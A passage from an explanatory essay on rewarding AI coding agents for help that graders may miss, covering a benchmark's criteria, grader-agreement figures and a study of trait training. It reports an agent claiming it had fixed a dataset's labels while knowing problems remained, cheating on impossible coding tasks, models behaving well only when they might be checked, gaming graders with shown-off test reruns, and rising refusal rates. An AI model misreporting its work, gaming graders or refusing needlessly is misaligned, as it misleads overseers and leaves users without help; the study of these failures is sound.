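| What the criteria assess | Criteria | Able to fail an attempt |
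|---|---|---|
| Whether the code works | 391 | 171 (44%) |
| Design, maintainability and security | 271 | 53 (20%) |
| Whether the agent checked its work | 255 | 58 (23%) |
| Unstated risks and flawed assumptions | 182 | 51 (28%) |
| Sensible choices and avoiding needless complexity | 106 | 14 (13%) |
| Truthful reporting | 90 | 66 (73%) |

The grader therefore assesses maintainability and restraint, but those criteria seldom decide whether an attempt passes. A misleading report is much more likely to decide the result. Training on the benchmark's continuous score, which gives partial credit, would reward good design more often.

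Two cases are similar to the web shop's log repair. In one, the user asks the agent to fix a typo in a configuration file, but deploying the fix could replace a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The criteria reward an agent that warns the user first. In the other, a user of a charity app asks for a way to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, and all 267 of its tests passed, but the app already had that feature. The criteria reward pointing this out and asking what the user needs, so an agent can get credit for not writing code.

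Heiner and colleagues tested whether a model can apply such criteria by comparing three candidate graders with software engineers on five tasks. The models agreed with an engineer on 85% to 86% of 293 verdicts, about as often as a second engineer did (85%). When asked which of two attempts was better, the second engineer matched the first on 14 of 15 pairs, Gemini 4 Argon on 14, Claude Fable 5.1 on 13 and GPT-6 Astra on 9. This second test matters more for training with GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task, but 15 pairs are too few to rank the graders.

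These figures don't directly validate the grader in use, because GPT-6 Sol was not one of the three models. (In an internal comparison that used the same human labels, it was judged on par with frontier graders.) Where the three models agreed, the engineers saw that verdict before giving their own, which may have raised their agreement with the models. The study tests whether graders apply a criterion correctly, but not whether the list of criteria includes everything that matters. An agent that repairs a growing log would get credit only if the task's author had known about the log or written a criterion broad enough to cover it.

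Heiner and colleagues report no model trained on scores from *sudo L7*, which is an evaluation, but one of their cases suggests what such training might encourage. Asked to make a dataset's fraud labels trustworthy, Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. But Opus opened its report by saying it had fixed the labelling, although it knew problems remained, and it failed. Sonnet fixed one real bug, added checks that would expose the other problems, and said what it could not fix without the data. The best agent would repair as much as Opus and report as carefully as Sonnet. A pass-or-fail reward would encourage the careful reporting, but would encourage the extra repairs only if a decisive criterion required them.

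### Training the disposition

The remedies so far depend on someone noticing each kind of help at some point. A model with a general habit of looking after the user might also provide help that no grader anticipated. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether training can make good behaviour generalise in this way. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong, and generated realistic conversations to stress-test these traits in twelve fields, such as medicine, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response.

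They then replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mix with these conversations and compared the result with a model that had the same amount of training on the normal mix alone. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

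Another version added only conversations about health. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. A version that added no health or science conversations still improved on health evaluations. Training can therefore change behaviour in areas where the new criteria never applied.

As a control, the researchers trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the specific criteria. This model showed no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, while the model trained on the specific criteria improved significantly on seven. Many raters judge roughly general helpfulness, so asking graders more specific questions may help more than giving them harder conversations.

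The gains came with more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats and from 13.2% to 23.9% on alignment evaluations, though many of those evaluations invite harmful behaviour. Refusals don't explain the main result, because the model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

None of the evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues describe measures help that a grader would miss. The training included two related traits. "Dense usefulness" means packing practical value into a short answer, which should favour leaving out an unnecessary paragraph, and "option-preserving patience" covers delayed effects. Neither was among the seven traits that the researchers scored directly. They did score metacognitive transparency, but that trait favours visible help by definition, because it means making assumptions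 and uncertainty visible.

The evaluations outside the training fields are still relevant, because the training criteria never rewarded the behaviour they measure. But each had its own grader, so a model that had learned to behave well whenever somebody might be checking could also improve on all of them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use prompts from real users, which are harder to recognise as tests. The model improved on 14 of these, with a smaller average gain of 3.6 points across the sixteen. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that awareness of being evaluated may still contribute. A more direct test would give both models software projects with hidden faults that the user never mentions and count how many each repairs.

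### Costs, reach and new incentives

Each of the four remedies makes a different kind of help visible and gives the model something new to display. The last column of the table is mostly inference, because only the first and last remedies have been used to train a model.

| Remedy | Main cost | Invisible help it can reach | What becomes worth displaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight feedback | Simulating an outcome for each session, or waiting for a real one | Later benefits and avoided harm, if the simulation includes them | Results that arrive before the simulation ends |
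| Modelling the rater's beliefs | An accurate model of what raters overlook, which nobody has yet built | Any benefit that raters sometimes notice | Signs that the reward model reads as a valued feature |
| Inspecting the work | Expert criteria for each task and an agent to grade each attempt | Good design, warnings and restraint that the criteria cover | Checks in the session record and carefully worded reports |
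| Training for beneficial traits | Writing the scenarios and criteria, and 5% of the training mix | Possibly help that nobody anticipated, but this is untested | Stated uncertainty, caution and openness to correction |

Trait training seems to require the least work per task, because its effects spread to tasks nobody wrote criteria for. Inspection takes the most work to extend, since senior engineers have to write and review each task. Hindsight feedback falls between them. In the shopping experiments, generating the comparisons took more than two days, and fine-tuning took one or two. Those experiments used small models and short conversations, and simulating a month of server operation would take far longer.

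Asking for more evidence can cause overjustification, in which an agent gives up some performance to display its good work. Whether it does depends largely on who has to produce the evidence. In the simplified NumPy example, requiring every agent to print a log gets the package installed but loses 2 of the 10 points that a quiet installation earns. If the grader instead checks the machine for NumPy, the quiet installation scores highest, and the agent has no reason to display its work.

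Inspection doesn't always have this advantage. *sudo L7* also assesses whether the agent checked its work, and its pass rate doesn't account for the time this takes. An agent trained on such scores could learn to rerun tests whose results it already knows, because the grader will see the reruns in the record. The criteria against needless complexity discourage this, but they can fail an attempt in only 7 of the 60 tasks. Trait training has a similar weakness, since rewarding visible uncertainty may produce caveats that readers don't need.

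Making work visible is sometimes worth the effort, as with the sentence that tells the web shop's owner about the log repair. But a developer who rewards evidence should also measure what the agent does to produce it, including extra tests, longer reports and unnecessary refusals.
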